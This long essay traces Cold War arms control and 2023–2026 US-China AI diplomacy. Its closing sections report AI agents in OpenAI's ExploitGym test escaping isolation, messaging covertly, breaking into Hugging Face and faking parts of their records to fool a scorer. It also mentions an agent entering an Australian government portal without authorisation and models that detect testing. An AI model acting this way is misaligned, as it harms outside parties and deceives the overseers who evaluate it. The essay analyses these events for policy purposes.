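| Subject | Palme Commission, 1982 | Gorbachev, February 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Rivals must achieve it with each other, not against each other | Soviet-American security "can only be mutual" |
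| Nuclear war | Nobody can win it | Nobody can win it, and nobody can any longer win the arms race |
| Deterrence | Something must take its place | Security cannot rest forever on fear of retaliation |
| Superiority | It does not bring security | Seeking it cannot bring anyone political gain |
| Balance of forces | Rough parity at much lower levels | The lowest possible level, without nuclear weapons |

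Gorbachev combined these ideas with older ones. He called the United States the locomotive of militarism and said the groups behind its arms industry would lose profits if the world disarmed. He also repeated a Soviet formula that the USSR would not claim more security than others or accept less. The CIA's *The 27th CPSU Congress* (1986) judged that the congress had not made the decisive break with the past that some had predicted.

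Similar wording does not prove that Gorbachev took the idea from Palme. He credited nobody when he said that security had to be mutual. Palme was assassinated in Stockholm three days later. Dahlgren, who had worked for Palme, recalls that when Gorbachev spoke about Palme afterwards, he explicitly referred to Palme's and Bahr's ideas. A later Swedish-led report repeats this, but its source is an interview with Dahlgren, so it is not independent evidence.

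The ideas were also in wide circulation. Holloway points out that the principles of Gorbachev's "new thinking", including mutual security, were not new in themselves. Reagan had used the line about nuclear war in the same month that the commission adopted its report, so neither he nor Gorbachev needed to get it from Palme. Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, Anatoly Chernyaev, wrote in an essay published by the National Security Archive that Gorbachev had not invented most of the ideas but had turned them into policy.

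Other Western ideas may have reached Moscow. In *Beyond pleasant lunches*, Knight (2026) traces how the work of Lutz Unterseher, a West German defence researcher, reached Gorbachev's foreign policy advisers, and says it "likely" helped shape one of Gorbachev's major decisions. Such claims would be stronger if a historian found an internal Soviet memorandum that cited the Western work and recommended the decision Gorbachev then made.

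Brezhnev told the party congress of 1976 that détente could not abolish the class struggle. Gorbachev's new thinking, in Holloway's account, put basic human interests such as peace above the interests of any class. A leader who believed this had less reason to quarrel with Washington over a revolution in Africa.

### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and remove all Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe. He also dropped the old Soviet demand to count British and French missiles on the American side. By the end of the first night the negotiators had agreed on much of this. Reagan then proposed to abolish all ballistic missiles within ten years, and Gorbachev responded by proposing to abolish all strategic weapons. Reagan said he would be willing to abolish nuclear weapons altogether,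 and Gorbachev agreed.

All of this depended on an agreement about SDI. Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine their work on space-based defences to the laboratory. Reagan refused, because he had promised Americans that he would develop a shield and thought laboratory research could not produce one. He compared having a shield to keeping gas masks after governments had banned poison gas, and offered to share the technology. Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. The summit ended without an agreement.

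Besides disagreeing over a word, Reagan and Gorbachev faced a strategic problem, because a missile shield matters more as arsenals shrink. In the earlier example, 100 interceptors stopped only 7 percent of an attack by 1,000 single-warhead missiles. If both countries cut their forces to 100 such missiles, the same defence would stop 70 percent, and a country with a shield and a few hidden missiles might be able to threaten one that had neither. Reagan wanted a shield in case somebody cheated on disarmament, but Gorbachev could not safely disarm while Reagan was building one.

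Shared fear had brought the leaders very close to a bargain, but it did not settle how each would be protected if the other broke it. They also had not consulted their allies. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was appalled, because NATO's defence still relied on nuclear weapons.

### The INF Treaty

Medium-range missiles were easier to deal with on their own. In his congress report, Gorbachev had offered to settle those in Europe separately from SDI and strategic weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Highlights of Gorbachev Talk to 27th Congress*, he named them as one of two subjects on which the next summit could reach an agreement. At Reykjavik he made them part of a package that included SDI, but in February 1987 he separated them again. Over the following months he also agreed to give up medium-range missiles in Asia and shorter-range missiles.

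Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all Soviet and American ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Council on Foreign Relations fellow Chris McGuire argues that the treaty heavily favoured the United States because it didn't cover missiles on ships and aircraft, where the Americans were ahead.

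The INF Treaty was less unequal than the missile counts suggest. Gorbachev gave up 1,000 more missiles than Reagan did, but in return he removed a direct threat to his own country. The American missiles in Europe could hit the Soviet Union, and Soviet generals feared that the new Pershing II could destroy their command posts within minutes. The SS-20s could not reach the United States, so the main threat Reagan removed was to his allies.

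The Soviet position on inspection changed more. Khrushchev had felt humiliated in 1963 when Washington turned down his offer of three inspections a year. Gorbachev told the congress in 1986 that disarmament without verification was impossible, though he added that verification without disarmament was pointless. That September, at a conference in Stockholm, 35 countries agreed to let one another's inspectors watch military exercises, though no country had to accept more than three inspections a year.

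The INF Treaty went much further. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors checked these lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, and then returned at short notice to make sure no others had appeared. They could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and fewer later. For up to thirteen years they could also keep watch outside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk mattered because workers there assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20.

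A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier, as it would have under Baruch's plan of 1946. Any SS-20 that an inspector or a satellite found after the deadline for destroying them was a violation, so nobody had to count the rest. The missiles were also recognisable, unlike the disguised Soviet germ weapons plants.

For years the Americans had demanded inspections that they expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev began accepting them, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American weapons plants, and in 1987 they dropped their demand to inspect any suspicious site at any time.

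In September 1987, three months before the INF Treaty, the two governments agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that they had promised in Geneva to study. Sam Nunn had promoted the idea in the Senate with John Warner, who had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The centres opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Leaders still used the hotline in emergencies, while staff at the centres exchanged routine notices, including warnings of missile tests and the data that INF inspectors needed.

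### Ideas, decline or pressure?

Historians and political scientists disagree about why the Soviet Union made most of the concessions. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), emphasises the role of scientists, doctors and others who worked across the East-West divide. Risse-Kappen (2009) makes a similar argument in *Ideas do not float freely*, an article first published in 1994. He says that theories based on power or domestic politics cannot explain the particular content of the new Soviet policy, and that the effect of contacts across the divide depended on each country's political system. In the Soviet Union a handful of people decided foreign policy, so outsiders had trouble influencing it, but once the top leader accepted an idea, it could become policy quickly.

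Evangelista's strongest case is nuclear testing. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined, but Gorbachev continued the pause for a year and a half against the wishes of his weapons designers. In 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site. Soviet scientists and the foreign colleagues they met at conferences had promoted both ideas.

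In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000–2001), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth answer that the economy left Moscow little choice. Soviet growth had been slowing for years, and the armed forces probably consumed 15 percent of national output or more. Western companies were also spreading research and production across many countries, and Soviet industry, shut out of these networks, was falling further behind in advanced technology. On this view, leaders became interested in new thinking because the old policy was too expensive. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that even many conservatives in the Soviet leadership accepted that the country had to retreat.

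Gorbachev's words support them. According to Chernyaev's notes, he told colleagues shortly before Reykjavik that if they failed to prevent another round of the arms race, they would lose it, because the country was already at the limit of its capabilities.

A third explanation is American pressure. McGuire combines it with the economic one, arguing that Gorbachev could not afford to continue the race while American missile defences and precision weapons were improving. Supporters of this view can also point out that the Soviet Union accepted roughly what Reagan had proposed in 1981, but only after NATO had deployed missiles that the United States could trade away.

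The timing fits poorly with the simple argument that American pressure produced Soviet concessions. When the American missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. Andropov and Chernenko faced the same military buildup and much the same economy as Gorbachev, but made no comparable concessions. By 1987 Congress was cutting Reagan's requests for SDI, so American pressure was easing just as Soviet policy became more flexible. Pressure gave Moscow a reason to change course, but it could equally have prolonged the confrontation.

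Economic decline has a related weakness as an explanation, because declining powers have often held on to what they had. The INF Treaty also saved little money, since nuclear missiles were cheap compared with tanks and soldiers, and destroying them under inspection cost extra. Economic decline therefore explains the large cuts in conventional forces that Gorbachev announced in December 1988 better than it explains his acceptance of inspectors at Votkinsk.

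Yet the ideas were available for years before they had much effect. Arbatov signed the commission's report in 1982, while Brezhnev was still in power, and Soviet policy did not change. Most likely, Soviet decline made a retreat attractive, and the new ideas made this kind of retreat seem safe. If Gorbachev had believed that only matching forces protected his country, he would have struggled to give up two missiles for every American one, however weak the Soviet economy was.

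Better evidence could further distinguish between the explanations. The case for ideas would be much stronger if Soviet officials who saw the same economic figures recommended different policies and those with Western contacts favoured concessions, and weaker if the officials agreed regardless of their contacts. Decisions that followed the new ideas even though they disadvantaged Moscow and saved it no money would also support that case. Records showing that Gorbachev made particular offers in response to particular American weapons would support the argument from pressure.

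The testing pause comes closest to showing that common security, rather than self-interest, guided Soviet policy. Gorbachev gave up a year and a half of nuclear tests while the Americans continued theirs, and saved little by it. But the pause also embarrassed Reagan before the Western public, so a cynic could see a selfish motive. The INF Treaty is a weaker test of common security, because removing the Pershing IIs served Soviet interests under any doctrine.

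### The end of the treaties

In 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START, which required deep cuts in strategic weapons. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. But the United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The INF Treaty was also weakening, and its inspections had ended as scheduled in 2001.

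In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it and complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. The two governments discussed the accusations for years without settling them. Meanwhile, China had never joined the 1987 treaty and had built many missiles of the kinds it banned, and both Russian and American officials complained that only their two countries had given them up. President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

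In June 2021 Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the Geneva statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared the same on 3 January 2022. Less than eight weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert.

The Olof Palme International Center tried to revive the Palme Commission's work with *Common Security 2022* (2022), published with a peace organisation and an international trade union confederation for the fortieth anniversary of the original report. Its six new principles extended common security from states to people, and it treated climate change and pandemics as threats alongside nuclear war. It called on governments to restore the INF Treaty, resume American-Russian talks on strategic stability, and ban automated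 systems for commanding nuclear weapons. Russian troops entered Ukraine while the report was being finished. It called the invasion a catastrophic breakdown in common security and argued that it made the report's ideas more necessary.

They may be right about the need, but the proposals lacked conditions that had made similar ones workable in 1987. The Olof Palme International Center noted that the leaders' declaration of January 2022 echoed the one from Geneva. In 1985, however, American and Soviet negotiators were already negotiating over specific weapons. Two years later, both leaders wanted an agreement enough to make concessions, both were willing to admit inspectors, and each could still retaliate if the other cheated. In 2022, only the ability to retaliate clearly remained. The INF Treaty was gone, New START inspectors had not travelled since the pandemic began in 2020, and Russia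 had massed more than 100,000 troops around Ukraine.

Putin could believe the sentence and still invade Ukraine, because he could exploit his opponents' fear of nuclear war. Biden kept American troops out of Ukraine and said that fighting between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. He also postponed a routine missile test so that Moscow would not misread it. Awareness of the shared danger probably helped keep the United States and Russia from fighting each other, but it did not stop the invasion.

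In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said it was absurd to let Americans inspect Russian bases while they were helping Ukraine attack those bases. This linkage went further than Carter's when he shelved SALT II. Russia still said it would respect New START's limits until the treaty expired. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for one more year if Washington did the same, but there would have been no inspections.

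New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, and they had not negotiated a replacement. No treaty now limited the size of the American and Russian nuclear forces. When Russia suspended New START, it had promised to keep giving the United States advance notice of long-range missile tests under an agreement that Reagan's and Gorbachev's governments signed in 1988.

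## 2023 to 2026: American and Chinese leaders agree to talk about AI

American leaders have had a direct line to Moscow since 1963, but they had none to Beijing until 1998. The American and Chinese defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. The equipment worked, but in several crises Chinese officials did not take American calls. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence.

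### Unanswered calls

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials spent hours trying to find a senior Chinese official who would talk to them. China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The United States said the balloon was spying, and China said it was studying the weather. Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

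Beijing has several reasons to distrust these lines. American ships and planes patrol close to China's coast, while Chinese forces rarely come near America's, so a line that makes such encounters safer mostly helps the United States. Chinese critics often compare it to giving a seat belt to a driver who wants to speed. Beijing also refuses to talk as a punishment, as in August 2022, when it cancelled several kinds of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. And a Chinese officer generally needs instructions from the Communist Party's leaders before speaking to a foreign government, but the leaders may not have agreed on any in the first hours of a crisis.

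Moscow had less reason to feel this way. Soviet and American crews harassed each other on roughly equal terms, so both navies gained from rules and quick explanations. Kosygin was the first to use the hotline in a crisis, in June 1967. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI emergency comes. The calls of 2001 and 2023 support their argument, since both times the two countries had ways to communicate and one of them chose not to use them.

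### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023. They restored the military contacts that Beijing had cut and agreed that their governments would discuss AI. Officials held the first meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the Geneva meeting was a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade.

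The contrast between the delegations was probably less sharp than that. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the delegation, but the agencies responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet also took part. The American leaders came from the National Security Council and the State Department, neither of which is a technical agency. The two governments differed more in their aims. Washington wanted to manage particular risks, whereas Beijing saw AI talks as a way to help steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had.

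At the talks, the Americans objected to the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and both governments said they wanted to continue.

Biden and Xi reached a more definite agreement that November, when they met in Lima, Peru. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In July 2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

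MacCarthy and Schonander doubt that the Lima statement was a bargain. In their view, each government had its own reasons to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other decided. The negotiators only had to settle when and how to say it. If they are right, the statement is likely to last, because keeping it requires no sacrifice from either side, but it is also poor evidence that either country would give up something it wanted.

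The Geneva channel did not outlast Biden's presidency. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and for more than a year his government negotiated with Beijing mostly about trade and computer chips. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks while the technology advanced so fast. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

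### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. Rather than release the model to the public, the company shared it with selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences. That group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

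MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point in the effort to restart the talks. It gave both governments reason to fear such models, since criminals or terrorists could use one to attack either country. It also gave them reason to compete, because whichever government had the best model could use it against the other.

Trump discussed AI with Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Afterwards a Fox News interviewer asked him about guardrails. In his reply, which Geopolitechs reproduces, he said the United States was leading China by a lot and that it was "a little hard" to talk of guardrails "when we are competing with each other". A few sentences later he said that "we want to have some guardrails". Kennedy had also combined rivalry and shared danger in one speech, but unlike Trump he explained how they fitted together.

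His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, telling CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This aim was narrow and easier to share than most, because it concerned a danger from outside both governments.

On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had published its own account two days earlier, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which opened with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not yet formally announced the AI dialogue. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*,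 compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments used the word stability, but Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine. Nixon and Brezhnev had taken a similar approach when they signed the Basic Principles of 1972.

Less than a month later, on 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a newly released version with added safeguards. The government later lifted the order for Fable 5, but in July only approved American users had access to the more powerful Mythos 5.

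### One channel, two texts

Over the summer, people in both countries suspected that talk of AI safety was a trick by the other side. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States win. In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry, but also quoted experts who called AI a shared asset of humanity.

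The talks restarted through the officials who negotiated tariffs. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable way of working. They also expected the AI talks to focus more on trade issues such as export controls.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called their discussion the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026). American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Bessent explaining that the world's top two AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". Sing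 Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) adds that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including AI agents that escape control.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. The two lists' passages on AI are nearly identical.

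| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on their "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The new channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers normally use the word more narrowly, for a system that far surpasses people at almost everything. The Chinese text does not use the new term, although the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

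This is probably only a difference in vocabulary, since American officials also use "SI" for the models that companies sell today. It could still cause trouble, because a channel for incidents needs a shared definition of an incident. Someone who wanted to avoid reporting a failure could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent. In 1972 the two sides at least signed the same text, though they later disagreed about what it meant.

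The Chinese account of the September meeting also said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from growing.

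### Shenzhen and the chip rules

On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the new dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide.

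Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later that week Bessent said the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product of the American chipmaker Nvidia. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, three days after the restrictions were announced.

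The meeting was friendly all the same. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a brief hug and quotes Trump's assurance that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as he and Xi were in charge. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, so that it "always remains under human control". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

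In a television interview on 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in the military use of AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

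These rules differ because the first would cover a drone that picks its own target during a battle, while the others might cover only the decision to start the battle. Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's general statement about human control but no agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the reported agreement would work. The Lima statement was narrower, but it concerned one clearly identified decision, and the White House published it as an understanding between the two presidents.

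In the same interview Bessent defended both a limit on the rivalry and an effort to win it, as officials had done in the Cold War. He said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but also that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. He was pleased that the new chip rules had curtailed China's remote access to computing power.

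It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due on 17 November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's report of that meeting doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, and neither did Bessent in the remarks AsiaOne quotes. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

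### Confidence-building or arms control?

Two weeks before Shenzhen, Lonergan argued that the September results were confidence-building measures rather than arms control. In her view, the dialogue and the channel would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they had no means of verification or enforcement.

That classification fits everything agreed up to September, with a small doubt about Lima. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to classify. A promise not to let AI conduct major military actions on its own would limit how states use weapons, as some arms control does. It would be arms control in the full sense if the two governments wrote it down, defined "major" and found a way to check compliance. For now it is a statement of intent that only one of the two governments has described in public. Whether they could go further depends on whether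 AI gives them a reason to limit themselves.

Many commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. The resemblance is mostly in the purpose.

| | Hotline, 1963 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published terms | A signed memorandum with a technical annex | One sentence in each government's list of results |
| Subject | Any emergency | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents" |
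| Users | The two leaders | Not stated |
| Medium | Typed text, each side in its own language | Not stated |
| Backup | A radio circuit besides the cable | Not stated |
| Staff | Operators and translators on duty day and night | Not stated |
| Trigger | The leaders' own judgement | "Serious" incidents, without a public definition |
| Duty to warn | None until a separate agreement in 1971 | Not stated |
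| Progress | In service ten weeks after signature | Staffing still unannounced more than seven weeks after the summit |

The comparison is a little unfair to the new channel, because governments can plan a system in detail without publishing the plans. The 1963 agreement did not define an emergency or require a reply either. Johnson and Kosygin did not need a definition, because countries friendly to each side were at war, which was clearly a crisis.

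An AI incident may be much less obvious. It could begin inside a private company, and a government cannot warn its rival about something it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an agent made by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have assumed that the US government had ordered the intrusion. The Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao works, warns that rivals could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

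A prompt message from Washington could help in such a case, but Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. During the 1967 war, Soviet leaders could ask their own navy whether Johnson was telling the truth about the American carriers. Chinese officials would have less evidence to check an American explanation against, at least in the first hours.

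Sending the message would also be awkward. Johnson used the hotline mainly to explain what his forces were doing, but an AI alert might mean admitting that an American company had lost control of its product and revealing what that product could do. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is therefore a better model than the hotline. It specified what kinds of events the two governments should report, so a warning fulfilled a duty and was less of a confession. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. No public commitment requires either side to send one or specifies how the other should respond.

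### The case for the talks and the case against

Supporters of the talks generally do not claim that the rivalry is fading. Xiao wants practical cooperation alongside competition and despite distrust. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to compare how they test models and reduce risks, and they want neither side to make its safety work depend on concessions from the other. They note that Chris McGuire, who wants tighter controls on chips for China, thinks such controls are compatible with cooperation on safety. The talks have some support from both parties in the Senate. James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor that the two leading innovators needed to discuss common limits. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

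The sceptics also come from both parties and both countries. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and expected the talks to lead to intellectual property theft. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that the May summit had left strategic competition unchanged. Before the September summit, a second Heritage paper (2026) favoured keeping American leverage and avoiding strategic concessions. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the race, and predicted that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

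Blumenthal's worry is reasonable where the two sides exchange testing methods, because a good test of whether a model can design a weapon may reveal something about how to design one. It is a weak objection to a channel that carries only warnings. Heritage's concern about concessions applies to little of what the governments have agreed so far, since neither has publicly given up any technology or capability. The Chinese commentators were right about the controls, which Washington tightened in November. Xi still met Trump three days later and called for closer coordination on AI.

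The sceptics have a stronger argument than any of these in the record of the crisis lines, which shows that China has stopped talking when it was angry. It could easily do so again with AI, because Bessent and He Lifeng run both the AI dialogue and the trade negotiations. The Incidents at Sea Agreement survived the invasion of Afghanistan partly because naval officers ran it and could keep it apart from other quarrels. The AI talks are not yet separate in this way. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the truce in their trade war runs until 10 January 2027.

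## Does AI give the rivals a reason to hold back?

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. Neither had to give up any capability to do so, but limits on how they develop the technology would require both to make large sacrifices. If the Cold War is a guide, they would accept such limits only if leaders on both sides believed in the danger, neither side expected to make itself safe by winning, and the balance of strength between them allowed a deal.

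### Belief in the danger

American and Soviet leaders knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, but they were slow to believe that they faced a shared danger. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb threatened humanity, and almost eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the hotline agreement.

The comparable danger with AI is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or government's intentions and they cannot stop it. Nobody has seen this happen on a scale that threatens a country. The case for fearing it comes mostly from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, they reward a system for producing the results they want. Systems with very different goals can earn that reward, so developers cannot tell from it why a system produced those results. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum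 and Leonard Dung, adds that advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Forecasts like these do not persuade everyone. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if we assume that people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a good reason not to ignore the danger, but it gives a sceptical president or general no observable evidence of it.

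### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents could hack. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

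The trouble began with tasks that were impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw could not be used to break into the program. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat. All the agents installed software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's downloads, and some began using the store as a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

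Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could have submitted the correct ones. But they believed that the automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords or keys exposed on the internet. The next morning the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers release unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code on those servers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours soon joined in. Their written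 reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. One agent had earlier handed out hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). About 7 percent of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined had also faked parts of them. The fakes they found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

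The break-in makes it hard to argue that capable agents will stay within the limits their developers set, or that the developers will notice when they don't. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments. But the agents were trying to get a good test score, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they were seeking power for its own sake. This was also not a full loss of control. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, though OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after that.

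The investigation also left out the two questions a worried government would most want answered: how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to cover either. The three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and they describe those AI agents as often unreliable.

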